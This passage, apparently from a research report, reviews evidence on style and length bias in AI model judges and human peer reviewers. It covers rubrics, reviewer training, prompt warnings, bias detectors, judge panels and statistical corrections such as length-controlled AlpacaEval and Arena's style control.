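The paper's abstract and main results report that three gains remain statistically significant after a correction for running 20 tests, but its list of claims and its discussion report two. The disputed gain is Claude's 7.3 points from step-by-step reasoning. The Holm–Bonferroni correction compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/20, the next with 0.05/19, and so on, which gives this result a threshold of about 0.0028. Soumik's regression gives a p-value of 0.0009, which is below the threshold, but McNemar's test, a simpler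 test of the same data, gives 0.004, which is above it. The paper probably mixed the two tests. It treats the regression as its main analysis, so the count should be three. Neither count includes a gain from the rubric alone.

The remedies also didn't transfer well to LLMBar, the test set with superficially attractive wrong answers. The combined remedy lowered Llama's agreement with the correct labels from 66.5% to 53.5%, and Gemini Pro's from 83.5% to 76.5%. Much of the decline probably came from the order swap, but the rubric alone lowered Llama's agreement to 58.5%. Step-by-step reasoning never lowered agreement on LLMBar, and it raised Claude's from 74.0% to 87.0%.

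### Better agreement, same style bias

Claude is the clearest example of a judge becoming more accurate without becoming less biased. The combined remedy gave it the largest gain in agreement with people, but its style bias score rose slightly, from 0.68 to 0.73. Gemini Pro's score barely changed, from 0.76 to 0.74, and Llama's fell from 0.40 to 0.35. Step-by-step reasoning alone reduced style bias more, to 0.49 for Claude and 0.60 for Gemini Pro, though both still strongly favoured markdown.

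These results are compatible because the two tests use different kinds of answer pairs. On MT-Bench, one answer is often better, and a more careful judge can notice which one. In the style test, both answers have the same content, so even a careful judge has no difference in content to find and can still choose based on formatting.

The combined remedy may have strengthened the preference for length. On the padded pairs, GPT-4o's length bias score went from −0.04 to +0.28, Claude's from −0.12 to +0.14 and Llama's from +0.44 to +0.56. Only Gemini Pro's score fell. A rubric that gives marks for completeness and depth could have this effect, since padding can look like both. But GPT-4o's score rose nearly as much with step-by-step reasoning alone, so the rubric's criteria can't fully explain the increase.

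Another reason these results don't settle whether structured scoring helps is that Soumik's judges wrote the criterion scores and the final choice separately, and nothing forced the two to match. A judge could give the plain answer 5 for accuracy and 4 for everything else, give the formatted answer 4 for everything, and still choose the formatted one. The experiment therefore tested whether thinking about criteria helps a judge, but not whether calculating the verdict from the criterion scores helps.

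The difference matters most for style. If a program adds up the scores, a developer can leave clarity out of a verdict on soundness or give it a small weight, but if the judge chooses freely, clarity can influence the verdict by any amount. Calculating the verdict from the existing scores would have been an easy extra test. It would also have shown whether the judges' preference for markdown affected only their clarity scores or their accuracy scores too. A scoring rule can work only if the accuracy scores are unaffected.

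### Errors that rubrics introduce

A rubric adds text to the prompt, and model judges react to details of that text that are unrelated to the answer. Li, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, changed three such details. They reordered the score descriptions (for example, listing 5 first and 1 last), replaced the numbers with letters or Roman numerals, and added a reference answer labelled with its own score.

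Reordering or relabelling changed between 16% and 28% of GPT-4o's scores, depending on the change and the test set. Reversing the order changed 46% of the small model Qwen3 8B's scores on one test set. Some of these changes must be noise, since a judge doesn't always give the same score twice, and the experiment did not rerun the original prompt to measure this.

Adding a reference answer scored 5 changed about 46% of GPT-4o's scores but improved their correlation with human scores. References scored 1 to 4 caused more problems because several judges tended to give the new answer a score similar to the reference's. Li and colleagues also recommend listing scores from high to low, but the evidence for this is weak. For GPT-4o, this order slightly raised the correlation on two test sets and slightly lowered it on the other two.

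Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, explain the order effect by treating a rubric as a multiple-choice question. A judge that picks a score from a list may favour a position in the list. To measure this, they showed each text to a judge with ten orderings of a five-point scale, so that every score appeared twice in every position. A judge without position bias would choose each position 20% of the time. On a set of news summaries, Gemma 3 27B chose the last position 31.4% of the time and the first 11.5%. GPT-OSS-20B preferred the first position, and the larger GPT-OSS-120B had almost no preference.

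The order of the criteria also mattered. When a prompt asked for several scores at once, moving a criterion up or down the list significantly changed its score in 58 of 60 tests. The largest change was 0.80 points on a five-point scale, for Qwen3.5 9B. That could easily be bigger than the difference in quality between two competing answers.

Xu and colleagues ranked four answers to each prompt twice, once using a fixed order of scores and once using an average over the ten orderings. The winner changed for 15% to 41% of prompts. Ties probably explain part of this, since a fixed order tends to produce whole-number scores and averaging produces finer ones. Still, the result is a concern for anyone who uses a rubric to pick the best of several answers.

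The remedy takes fairly little computation. Averaging over three different orderings gave about 70% of the improvement in agreement with people that ten orderings gave. Repeating the same order ten times gave only 8% of the improvement from ten orderings, because the judge made nearly the same error each time. Averaging over different orderings reduces an error that the rubric itself created, but it doesn't reduce style bias.

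Rubrics may cause a deeper problem if a judge's verdict depends more on the criterion than on the answer. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) trained a small classifier to predict a judge's yes-or-no verdicts from the wording of the criteria alone. The classifier beat chance on two benchmarks, one of which used medical questions and criteria written by clinicians.

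That result is weaker evidence of a problem than it seems, because some criteria are harder to satisfy than others. A teacher can often predict, without reading the papers, which exam question most students will fail, and this doesn't make the marking unfair. Bagaria and colleagues recognised this and ran two better tests. First they kept the criterion fixed and had a model write one answer that met it and one that broke it. The judge, Qwen2.5 7B, gave opposite verdicts in only 37.7% of 493 pairs. Then they kept the answer fixed and reversed the meaning of the criterion. The verdict reversed in 16.8% of cases for answers by Gemma and 32.2% for answers by Llama.

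A judge that gives the same verdict on a criterion and its opposite isn't really using the rubric. But the judge tested here was a small model from 2024, and another small model wrote the altered answers and criteria, probably with some mistakes. Stronger judges would presumably do better. It is worth repeating the test on any judge before trusting its rubric scores, since the only human labeling needed is a check that the reversed criteria really are opposites.

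### One answer scored in two ways

Yes-or-no items about content should leave less room for style to affect the score than a scale from 1 to 5. *GIM* (Patel, Rezende and McClain, 2026) describes a benchmark whose experts write items such as "Calculates the length of side AB as 12 meters", so that the judge only has to find the number. They avoid items such as "Calculates the length of side AB", which leave the judge to work out whether the calculation is right.

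Suppose the question is why ice floats on water. Answer A has a heading, bold text and a confident tone. It explains that ice is less dense than water because freezing traps air bubbles. Answer B is a single plain sentence: "I think ice is less dense because hydrogen bonds hold its molecules further apart than in water." A judge that goes by its overall impression might give A 8 out of 10 and B 6. With four content items, the result is very different:

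| Item | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| States that ice is less dense than liquid water | Yes | Yes |
| States that molecules are further apart in ice | No | Yes |
| Attributes the spacing to hydrogen bonds | No | Yes |
| Gives no false reason for ice floating | No | Yes |
| Score (share of items met) | 25% | 100% |

The heading and the bold text don't add to the score because no item covers them. The scores also show where A went wrong, so a person can check the verdict in a few seconds.

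Style can still bias the judge's decision about whether an answer meets an item. The judge might deny B credit for the first item because of the words "I think", or miss A's mistake about air bubbles because the sentence sounds authoritative. The last item is the most susceptible to this bias because the judge must evaluate the whole answer instead of looking for one statement.

The scoring rule can let style in too. In GIM, the judge gives each item a score *s* and reports its own confidence *c* in that score, both from 0 to 1. For *n* items, the total is

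total = (1/n) × sum of (s × c)

Suppose two answers meet all four items, but one hedges and the other doesn't. If the judge gives a confidence of 100% for the direct answer and 80% for the hedged one, the answers score 100% and 80%, even though the judge marked every item as met for both. The formula also takes points off an uncertain pass but leaves an uncertain fail at zero. Nobody has shown that hedging lowers scores this way in GIM, but it would be easy to test, and ignoring the confidence values would prevent the effect.

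The choice of items matters at least as much. Adding "Explains the answer clearly" would let the judge's overall impression back into the score. Adding "Gives an everyday example" would favour longer answers, which may be right if readers want examples. A long answer can also gain points by mentioning every possible explanation, so the list needs an item that penalises false ones.

Judges also differ in how strictly they apply the same items. Patel and colleagues had five models score the whole benchmark. Their scores had an average correlation of 0.92, but the most lenient judge's marks were up to 8.2 percentage points above the strictest one's. Such differences matter little when one judge ranks all the answers, but they can determine whether an answer passes a fixed cutoff.

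Good items also take a lot of expert time. Each GIM problem took about 11 hours, including the reference answer and reviews. More importantly, the experts could write "12 meters" because they knew the answer. For a new scientific paper, nobody knows the right answer in advance. A conference can write general items, such as whether the authors report how many participants dropped out, but these mostly check that information is present. Whether the experiment supports the conclusion is still a matter of judgement, which confident wording can sway.

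## Whether training, instructions or a change of judge helps

A rubric changes only the questions a judge answers. Journals have also tried to improve reviewers through training and feedback. Funders have experimented with who the reviewers are and how to combine their scores. Developers can do all of this with a model judge and can also change its weights.

### Training human reviewers

*Annals of Emergency Medicine* ran an unusually long series of trials on its own reviewers. Michael Callaham, then a senior editor, and two colleagues published the first two in 2002. In one, some of 51 low-rated reviewers received the editors' scores for their reviews and a short description of a good review, while the rest received nothing. Over about two years, 35 wrote enough reviews to be included in the analysis. Their average ratings, on a five-point scale, fell by 0.13 points with feedback and rose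 by 0.16 without it. In the other trial, half of 127 reviewers received stronger feedback, including an example of an excellent review. Among the 95 who wrote enough reviews, average ratings rose by 0.06 points with feedback and 0.12 without it.

Written feedback might be too weak, so Houry, Green and Callaham (2012) tested a more personal approach in *Does mentoring new peer reviewers improve review quality?* They paired new reviewers with highly rated senior reviewers, who discussed each of the newcomers' first three reviews with them. The analysis covered 490 reviews by 46 reviewers and excluded four people who never engaged with their mentors, which should, if anything, have made mentoring look more effective. Editors rated the mentored reviewers 3.5 on average and the others 3.4. By a rough calculation from the published intervals, the true effect could lie anywhere between −0.3 and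 +0.5 points, so the trial shows no sign of a useful gain but does not rule one out.

Training did a little better at the *BMJ*, where Sara Schroter and colleagues (2004) randomly assigned about 600 reviewers to a workshop, a self-taught package or no training. According to *What works for peer review and decision-making in research funding*, the self-taught group found more errors in manuscripts and recommended rejection more often, but the improvement didn't last. Bruce and colleagues report that trained reviewers spent about as long on a paper as untrained ones (117 minutes against 109).

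Hesselberg, Dalsbø and colleagues (2023), in *Reviewer training for improving grant and journal peer review*, reviewed ten randomised trials and concluded that training may lead to little or no improvement. Most of the trials were small, and many reviewers dropped out of the earlier ones.

None of these trials measured style bias. Most measured whether editors rated the reports higher, and a reviewer could write a better report while still giving too much credit to fluent papers. Editors may also favor longer reports, since evaluators at NeurIPS gave padded reviews higher marks.

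A direct test would give trained and untrained reviewers either the original or the polished version of the same papers, and check whether the score gap between versions is smaller for the trained group. Suppose polish raises scores by 0.20 standard deviations, as in Feld and colleagues' experiment, and training halves that. Detecting the change with 80% power would take about 12,500 independent ratings, or somewhat fewer if the analysis adjusts for differences between papers. The reviewer-training trials therefore provide almost no evidence about whether people can learn to ignore style. A test this large is easier to run on a model judge, which can produce 12,500 ratings in an afternoon.

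### AI feedback on 20,000 reviews

The largest trial of feedback to reviewers took place at ICLR's 2025 conference. Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, randomly selected about half of the conference's 44,831 reviews to receive comments from an AI system. About an hour after a reviewer posted a review, the system privately pointed out vague criticisms, questions that the submission already answered and unprofessional remarks. When one reviewer asked how a method performed on Llama, the system pointed to a table of results for Llama 2, and the reviewer changed the question to ask about Llama 3.

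Of the reviewers who received comments, 26.6% edited their reviews, compared with 9.4% in the control group. Reviews selected for feedback were an average of 14 words longer as a result, and those edited after feedback grew by 80 words. Authors' replies were also 6% longer.

Reviewers' scores barely changed. In the first weeks, 8.1% of reviewers in the feedback group changed at least one score, against 7.5% in the control group, and the average change in score did not differ significantly. The conference accepted 32.3% of papers with at least one selected review and 30.8% of papers with none. That difference isn't significant either, though by a rough calculation the data are compatible with a rise of up to about 3 percentage points.

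This fits Boudreau's claim that interventions change reviewers' behavior more than their conclusions. But the system never saw the scores, and its instructions were to improve the reviewer's existing comments, not to suggest new ones. The reviewer had also reached a verdict before the feedback arrived. A trial of comments such as "your soundness score seems to depend on the writing" might produce a different result.

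The evidence that the reviews improved is also weaker than it looks. Two researchers who didn't know which version was which preferred the edited review in 89 of 100 pairs, but Thakkar and colleagues drew these pairs from reviewers who had followed more than 60% of the suggestions. Edited reviews were usually longer, so some of the preference may be length bias, although edits like the one about Llama 3 do make a review more useful.

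### Telling a model judge to ignore style

The easiest remedy for a model judge's style bias is a warning in the prompt. In *Any Large Language Model Can Be a Reliable Judge*, Yang, Bao and colleagues tested this on Llama 3.1 70B, which had to choose between a short correct answer and a long wrong one. The warning raised its accuracy only from 56.2% to 57.6%.

Newer judges respond to some warnings but not others. Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, tested Claude Opus 4.6, gpt-oss-120b and Gemma 4 26B on questions with known answers. In each pair, a cue made the wrong answer more attractive. For example, the wrong answer had step headings and neatly set equations while the right one was plain text. They also tested self-critique, in which the judge examines its first verdict for signs of a named bias and then decides again. These are the average accuracies of the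 three judges:

| Cue favouring the wrong answer | No remedy | Warning in the prompt | Self-critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formatting | 94.7% | 94.1% | 97.1% |
| Length | 88.5% | 88.3% | 95.3% |
| Confident wording | 94.7% | 97.1% | 97.3% |
| Invented citations | 67.0% | 82.7% | 77.5% |

The warning helped a lot with invented citations and a little with confident wording, but not with formatting or length. Perhaps a judge can easily discount a citation once warned, while formatting is harder to discount because it affects how readable the whole answer is.

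Self-critique improved accuracy for every cue in the table, but some of the benefit depended on naming the right bias. Claude's accuracy on the length test was 94.0% with no remedy, 98.6% with a critique question about length, and only 94.8% with a general question about "any systematic bias". The general question didn't help on formatting. Yin and colleagues call the general critique nearly as effective as the specific one, which is true for answer order and emotional tone but not for length.

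These high accuracies don't contradict the strong preference for markdown in Soumik's tests, where the paired answers had the same content. Yin and colleagues tested whether formatting outweighs a factual error, which is a much easier test for a judge to pass.

Their test also can't detect overcorrection. The answer with the attractive style was always wrong, so a judge would get a perfect score just by penalising headings and confident wording. Ji and colleagues found a similar problem with research ideas, where notes from a general model seemed to make judges penalise impressive style. A fairer test would give the attractive style to the correct answer half the time.

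### A second model that looks for bias

Instead of relying on the judge to notice its own bias, Yang and colleagues trained a separate model, the Reasoning-based Bias Detector. They built it in five steps:

1. They made two versions of each test question, an ordinary one and one in which a cue favours the wrong answer. The cues were length, order, a claim that 90% of people prefer the wrong answer, and emotional tone.
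2. They ran a judge on both versions and labelled its verdict biased if it was right on the first and wrong on the second.
3. They gave a larger reasoning model the altered question, the judge's name and verdict, and the type of bias to look for. This model wrote an analysis ending in "yes" or "no".
4. They kept the analyses whose answer matched the label from step 2, about 1,670 in all.
5. They trained smaller models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, to write similar analyses.

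In use, the judge gives a verdict and the detector checks it for bias. If the detector finds none, the verdict is final. Otherwise the judge receives the detector's analysis and gives a new verdict, and the cycle repeats until the detector finds no bias or the process reaches a limit. The method doesn't change the judge's weights, so it also works with commercial models. It adds about 1.5 seconds per verdict.

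With the 8-billion-parameter detector, the average accuracy of eight judges on the length test rose by 37 percentage points. GPT-4o went from 71.6% to 91.2%, and Claude 3.5 Haiku from 22.6% to 87.0%. However, the test was an odd measure of length bias, because the correct option was just the final answer to a maths problem, averaging two tokens (word fragments), while the wrong option was a worked solution of about 139 tokens. A judge had to solve the problem to see that the short answer was right, so some of the gain may come from prompting the judge to do the maths rather than from removing a preference for length.

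The gains were much smaller on two existing test sets. The same detector raised average accuracy in the length condition by 1 and 2 points, and the 14-billion-parameter version raised it by 11 and 7 points.

Yang and colleagues checked for overcorrection with a set of questions in which the longer answer was always right. A detector trained only on the yes-or-no labels, without the analyses, scored zero on this set, so it had apparently learned to treat any choice of a long answer as biased. The detector trained on full analyses stayed accurate. This is good evidence that training on the written analyses matters, at least for the cues in the training data.

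Yin and colleagues tested the detector on three cues it had not been trained for. It helped all three judges with invented citations, but made all three worse on formatting, by 1.2 to 2.6 points, and two of them worse on confident wording. The losses were small, but self-critique, which needs no training, improved every one of these results. A detector built for length bias may therefore not catch a preference for bullet points.

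### Changing the judge's weights

In *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained the judge itself. They started with pairs of a better and a worse answer. GPT-4o then wrote additional bad answers that contained subtle errors but had an attractive feature, such as confident wording or elegant formatting. A further check removed any that were better than the good answer.

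Judges that explain their verdicts were trained in two stages. They first imitated examples of careful reasoning by GPT-4o. They then judged new pairs of answers on their own, and a reinforcement learning algorithm rewarded them for picking the better one.

Reward models, which return only a number, were trained to reduce this loss:

loss = −log [ G / (G + B + D₁ + … + Dₙ) ]

G is exp(*s*/τ) for the good answer, where *s* is the model's score and τ is 0.5. B is the same quantity for the ordinary bad answer, and each D is the same quantity for a decorated bad answer. Suppose the good answer and a single decorated one both score 2, while the ordinary bad one scores 1. The loss is then 0.76. If the decorated answer's score falls to 1, the loss drops to 0.24. Training therefore pushes the model towards scoring decorated bad answers no higher than ordinary bad ones.

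The next table shows results for Qwen2.5 7B, used as a judge that explains its verdicts, on a test of twelve biases. The first column of numbers gives the share of correct verdicts that became wrong when a cue favoured the worse answer.

| Training | Correct verdicts overturned | Accuracy without the cue | Accuracy with the cue | Accuracy on RM-Bench, a general test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.9% | 71.7% | 61.4% | 45.8% |
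| Ordinary pairs only | 20.7% | 73.1% | 64.9% | 61.8% |
| Ordinary pairs and biased ones | 10.8% | 72.1% | 77.4% | 59.3% |

Adding biased examples to the training halved the share of overturned verdicts but lowered scores on four general tests by 0.7 to 3.7 points. Using more of them lowered scores further. With equal numbers of biased and ordinary pairs, accuracy on one general test fell from 61.6% to 53.2%, with no further drop in bias.

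But this judge was 5 points more accurate with the misleading cue than without it, whereas an indifferent judge would be equally accurate in both cases. By a rough calculation, adding a cue in favour of the worse answer turned 47% of its mistakes into correct verdicts, compared with 26% for the judge trained on ordinary pairs. The first judge may have learned to treat polish as a sign of a bad answer, which its training data would encourage. Alternatively, the altered pairs may have been easier, because Zhou and colleagues kept only those on which another model agreed with the original human preference. Their main measure can't separate these explanations, because it counts only correct verdicts that become wrong.

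All twelve biases in the test were also in the training data, so the study doesn't show whether the training protects against new biases. The detector's trouble with formatting is a reason to doubt that it does, although the detector is a different method.

### Why the human results may not carry over

Training a reviewer has little in common with training a model. The reviewers in the mentoring trial wrote about ten reviews each over four years, so even successful mentoring would have affected few papers. The *BMJ*'s training helped at first, but the effect wore off. Training a model changes its weights, which affects every later verdict by every copy of that model until someone trains it again.

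Zhou and colleagues' judge also got far better feedback than the reviewers did. Reviewers got a general rating from an editor long after they had read the paper, and no one could tell them the right verdict. The judge got an immediate reward on thousands of pairs with a known better answer. Zhou and colleagues could also vary the polish deliberately, so that the judge saw many cases in which preferring the more polished answer was a mistake.

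Boudreau attributes the weak results to reviewers lacking expertise that a workshop can't supply. That explanation would apply to a model asked to judge whether a paper is important, but much less to style bias, because learning to stop rewarding bullet points requires no new scientific knowledge.

Training is also risky because it is permanent. A judge that learns to penalize good formatting will be unfair to everyone who uses it, while a reviewer who overcorrects after a workshop affects only a few authors. A warning in the prompt is easier to undo than training.

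### A more expert judge or one that can check

Instead of training its reviewers, a journal can choose different ones. Boudreau, Guinan, Lakhani and Riedl (2016) randomly assigned 142 researchers to evaluate 150 medical research proposals. Reviewers gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own field. Experts may notice more problems, have stricter tastes or see the applicants as rivals. The experiment had no independent measure of the proposals' quality, so it can't show whether expertise makes scores more accurate.

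William Baxt and colleagues (1998) planted errors in an invented manuscript and sent it to reviewers at *Annals of Emergency Medicine*, so they had a known standard to score the reviews against. The reviewers missed about two thirds of the major errors, yet only about 7% recommended acceptance. One serious flaw is enough to reject a paper. If a reviewer has an independent one-in-three chance of spotting each error, the chance of missing every error is under 2% in a paper with ten errors and 67% in a paper with one. A judge can therefore reject badly flawed papers and still miss the only serious error in an otherwise good paper.

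For model judges, the obvious counterpart of expertise is a more capable model. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, misleading cues overturned 10.2% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's correct verdicts and 35.2% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's. The figure was 42.4% for Prometheus, a model trained specifically for judging, so specialist training doesn't necessarily make a judge less easily misled. The best judge also depends on the cue. Claude did better than OpenAI's o4-mini on length (11.2% against 30.5%) but worse on formatting (22.1% against 13.7%). A newer judge isn't necessarily steadier either, as the comparison of 2026 models with GPT-4o showed.

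A judge's ability to check claims may matter more than its general capability. A judge that can't tell whether an answer is right can fall back on style, while a reference answer, a calculator or a search engine gives it a better basis for judging. Li and colleagues found that adding a full-mark reference answer improved GPT-4o's agreement with human scores, which supports this view, although they didn't measure style bias.

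In *PeeriScope* (Ebrahimi, Sadeghian and colleagues, 2026), language models rated peer reviews after reading only the review and the paper's title and abstract. GPT-4o's ratings had a rank correlation with human ratings of 0.48 for comprehensiveness but only 0.12 for factual accuracy. The lack of access to the full paper may partly explain the low correlation for accuracy, since a model can hardly verify a reviewer's statements about a paper it hasn't read. It can't be the whole explanation, because the correlation for clarity was also 0.12, and a judge needs only the review to assess clarity.

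Verification also has to affect the verdict. In Yin and colleagues' experiment, when Claude critiqued its own verdicts, it typically recognised that a citation was invented and the claim false, but still called its original verdict unbiased because the answer was relevant to the question. Self-critique corrected only 28 of 106 mistakes, while a warning before judging corrected 62. A search tool would have given Claude only information it already had. A better instruction might be to reject any answer whose central claim fails the check.

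No study described here compared the same judge's style bias on the same answers with and without a search tool. That experiment would be cheap and would show whether developers should pay for a larger judge or for better tools.

### What more judges can fix

Funders often have reviewers discuss proposals together, partly in the hope of correcting individual mistakes. Mikael Fogelholm and colleagues (2012) tested this at the Academy of Finland by having two matched panels evaluate the same 65 proposals. In each panel, two members first scored each proposal separately on a six-point scale, and then the panel discussed it and agreed on a score.

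The two panels' agreed scores differed by at least two points for 26% of proposals. When the researchers averaged the two separate scores within each panel, the averages differed that much for only 14%, partly because an average of two scores is less likely to be extreme. The panels agreed on whether a proposal was good enough to fund in 69.2% of cases with averaging and 64.6% with discussion. A measure that corrects for chance agreement was 0.23 for both methods. Discussion therefore did not make the scores more reliable.

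Averaging works by cancelling errors that differ between judges, and it can't cancel an error they share. Suppose each judge's score for an answer is

score = quality + *b* + noise

where *b* is 0.5 for a formatted answer and 0 for a plain one, and the noise is independent with a standard deviation of 1. The plain answer is better by 0.3 points. On average, the formatted answer still scores 0.2 points higher, and this gap stays the same however many judges there are:

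| Number of judges | Standard deviation of the gap in average scores | Chance that the worse, formatted answer wins |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.41 | 56% |
| 25 | 0.28 | 76% |
| 100 | 0.14 | 92% |

With a hundred judges, the verdict is very reliable and nearly always wrong. The same goes for running one model a hundred times.

A panel of different models is less biased if the models' biases differ in direction. Soumik's five judges had an average length bias of 0.18, well below Llama's 0.44, because GPT-4o and Claude slightly favoured shorter answers. On formatting, all five were biased in the same direction, and their average was 0.53, lower than the worst judge's 0.76 but much higher than GPT-4o's 0.10.

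Taking a majority vote can be worse than averaging because it can turn several moderate preferences into a strong one. If five judges with scores like these voted independently and never called a tie, the formatted answer would win about 92% of the majority votes. The panel's bias score would be 0.85, higher than that of any member. Real votes aren't independent, so the true figure would probably be lower.

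Mixed panels have a clearer advantage against self-preference, as Margalit and colleagues' results suggested, because each model favours different answers. In *Replacing Judges with Juries*, Pat Verga and colleagues (2024) found that a panel of smaller models from different families agreed with people better than a single large judge did, and favoured its own members' answers less. This advantage is lost when one model plays every persona on a panel, like the one that did worse than section-by-section review in Thorne and colleagues' tests.

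Judges who debate can correct one another's mistakes, but they can also copy one another. Human reviewers do this readily. In two grant competitions at Harvard Medical School, Jacqueline Lane and colleagues (2022) showed reviewers fake scores, supposedly from other reviewers, and let them revise their own. The fake scores contained no information about the proposal, yet reviewers moved away from them in only 2 of 761 cases. Model judges may have a similar problem. *Judging with Many Minds* (Chiyu Ma and colleagues, 2025) found that debate sharply increased several biases, including length bias, after the first round, and that later rounds didn't undo the increase. A separate model that read the judges' verdicts and made the final decision was more resistant to these biases. A developer who wants several opinions should therefore collect them before the judges see each other's answers.

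## Correcting the scores statistically

Averaging over more judges can't remove a bias they all share. Another option is to estimate how much style affects the verdicts and subtract that amount afterwards, without changing the judge or the text. The hard part is separating the effect of style from the effect of everything that tends to come with it.

### A win rate at equal length

AlpacaEval, one of the main chatbot benchmarks, consists of 805 instructions. The tested model and a baseline model, GPT-4 Turbo, answer each one. A judge, also based on GPT-4 Turbo, then gives the probability that the tested model's answer is better, and the average of these probabilities is the win rate. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) reports that the baseline model's win rate against its own ordinary answers was 64.3% when it was told to answer in as much detail as possible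 and 22.9% when it was told to be concise.

Their remedy was to ask what the win rate would be if both answers had the same length. They first fitted a logistic model to the judge's verdicts:

log odds of a win = model term + *c* × tanh(length gap / SD of length gaps) + question term

The model term is the tested model's general advantage over the baseline. The question term accounts for some questions being harder for the baseline than others. The coefficient *c* measures how much the judge's preference changes with length, and the tanh function flattens out, so making a very long answer even longer has little effect. They then set the length gap to zero for every question and averaged the predicted win probabilities.

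Suppose the fit for some model gives a model term of −0.3 and a *c* of 0.9, and the benchmark has only three questions:

| Question | Question term | Length gap (in SDs) | Predicted chance of a win | With the length gap set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | −0.5 | 1.0 | 47% | 31% |
| History | 0 | 2.0 | 64% | 43% |
| Cooking | +0.5 | 0.5 | 65% | 55% |
| Average | | | 59% | 43% |

For the history question, tanh(2) is 0.96, so the log odds are −0.3 + 0.9 × 0.96 = 0.57, which is a probability of 64%. Without the length term, the log odds are −0.3, which is a probability of 43%. After the correction, the model seems worse than the baseline instead of better.

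On the real benchmark, the correction made it much harder to raise a score by being wordy. The baseline's win rate varied only between 41.9% and 51.6% across the three prompts. An older version of GPT-4, whose answers were 44% shorter than the baseline's, rose 20 places.

The correction also created a new way to cheat. A developer could cut a model's answers to a few characters wherever they were worse than the baseline's, so that the regression would attribute the losses to length. When GPT-4's answers were cut this way, the correction raised its win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. Dubois and colleagues therefore penalised large values of *c*, so that the regression attributes poor results to the model first and to length only if necessary. This lowered the corrected win rate to 12.2%, still more than three times the uncorrected figure.

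Their main evidence that the corrected scores are accurate is that the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on people's votes, rose from 0.94 to 0.98. The improvement was not quite significant (p = 0.07, with 38 models). More importantly, the leaderboard's votes were not corrected for length at the time, and people like long answers too. The higher correlation suggests that the original benchmark rewarded length more than voters did, but it can't show that the corrected ranking is right.

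### Style control for human votes

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, shows people two anonymous answers and asks which is better. It ranks models with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each model a strength β and assumes that

log odds that A beats B = β(A) − β(B)

In August 2024, LMSYS, the group that ran the leaderboard, added style to this formula (*Does style matter?*, 2024). The new terms are the differences between the two answers in length and in the numbers of headers, lists and bold elements, each multiplied by its own coefficient. The method first divides each difference by the two answers' total, so that 20 extra words matter more in a 40-word answer than in a 520-word one. It then standardises the result.

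The coefficient was 0.249 for length and between 0.019 and 0.031 for each kind of markdown. All else equal, an answer one standard deviation longer than its rival therefore had a 56% chance of winning. Without the length term, the coefficient for lists was 0.111 instead of 0.031, so most of the apparent preference for lists arose because answers with more lists also tend to be longer.

Style control moved GPT-4o mini from 6th place to 11th and Grok-2 mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. The calculation uses only the votes and some counts from the text, so it works equally well for human and model voters.

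Arena still uses the same basic method in 2026. Its *FAQ* describes a Bradley–Terry ranking with extra features for style, and Arena publishes its text, vision, search and document rankings both with and without style control. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* describes an extended version that also counts emojis and classifies an answer's tone from very negative to very positive.

According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the method now corrects for more than style. In March 2026 Arena began turning some ordinary chats into comparisons, and found that people favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the one they had been talking to. In May it added a term to correct for each of these biases. Arena had found in August 2025 that style affects votes on search answers differently from votes on ordinary chat, and made the uncorrected ranking the default for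 search. A correction estimated on one kind of task may therefore be wrong for another.

The changelog doesn't give the size of these effects, but a rival leaderboard shows how much style control can change a ranking of models newer than those of 2024. In Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), answers 2,000 tokens shorter than the competing answer won 20% of the time, and those 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. Controlling for length, markdown and loading time moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from first place to fourth and GPT-5 Chat from second to first.

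### Harsh and lenient reviewers

Peer review's closest counterpart corrects for the reviewer instead of the text. Some reviewers give low scores to everything, which is unfair to the papers they happen to get. The usual model is

score = paper quality + reviewer offset + noise

where the offset is negative for a harsh reviewer and positive for a lenient one. Suppose a paper gets 6, 6 and 4, and the third reviewer usually scores papers 1.5 points lower than the other people reviewing them. Correcting the 4 to 5.5 raises the paper's average from 5.3 to 5.8, which could easily change the decision.

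Machine learning conferences have tried this, with mixed results. John Platt and Christopher Burges described a method of this kind in 2012, and Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence used a similar model when they ran the reviewing for NeurIPS in 2014. Cortes and Lawrence later estimated that about half the variation in scores was subjective. An offset can't correct a reviewer's dislike of a particular paper. John Langford, who helped run the reviewing for the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2012, reported that the conference had tried normalising reviewers' scores and generally found it harmful.

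One likely reason is that each reviewer scores only a few papers. Suppose reviewers' offsets have a standard deviation of 0.5 points and the noise in each score has a standard deviation of 1. If a conference estimates a reviewer's offset by comparing their scores on *n* papers with the average of two other reviewers' scores on the same papers, the standard error is about √(1.5/*n*), ignoring the other reviewers' offsets. With four papers it is 0.61, so subtracting the estimate would replace a typical error of 0.5 with a larger one.

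A more cautious conference would subtract only part of the estimate. In this example the best fraction is 40%, which reduces the typical error from 0.5 to 0.39. That improvement is useful, but it won't change a conference's decisions much. The correction also assumes that a reviewer is equally harsh on everything, but a real reviewer may be harsh on theory and generous to experiments.

A model judge can score a thousand papers that other judges have also scored, which brings the standard error down to 0.04. A developer can then go further and estimate separate offsets for different subjects, or the effect of style on that particular judge:

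score = quality + judge offset + *s* × style + noise

Four papers are too few to estimate a personal *s* for a human reviewer. The offset matters less for model judges, since one judge often scores every text and shifts all the scores equally. It still matters when different judges score different texts, or when a text has to pass a fixed cutoff. Correcting the offset doesn't reduce style bias, because a judge can give the same average score as other judges and still favour polished papers.

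However, more data removes only the random error. If polished papers are also better papers, *s* will include some of the effect of that quality, and even a thousand papers will give a precise but biased estimate.

### Corrections based on disagreement

Style control requires someone to name the cue in advance. Two newer methods instead look for signs of bias in how the judges' verdicts differ or vary together.

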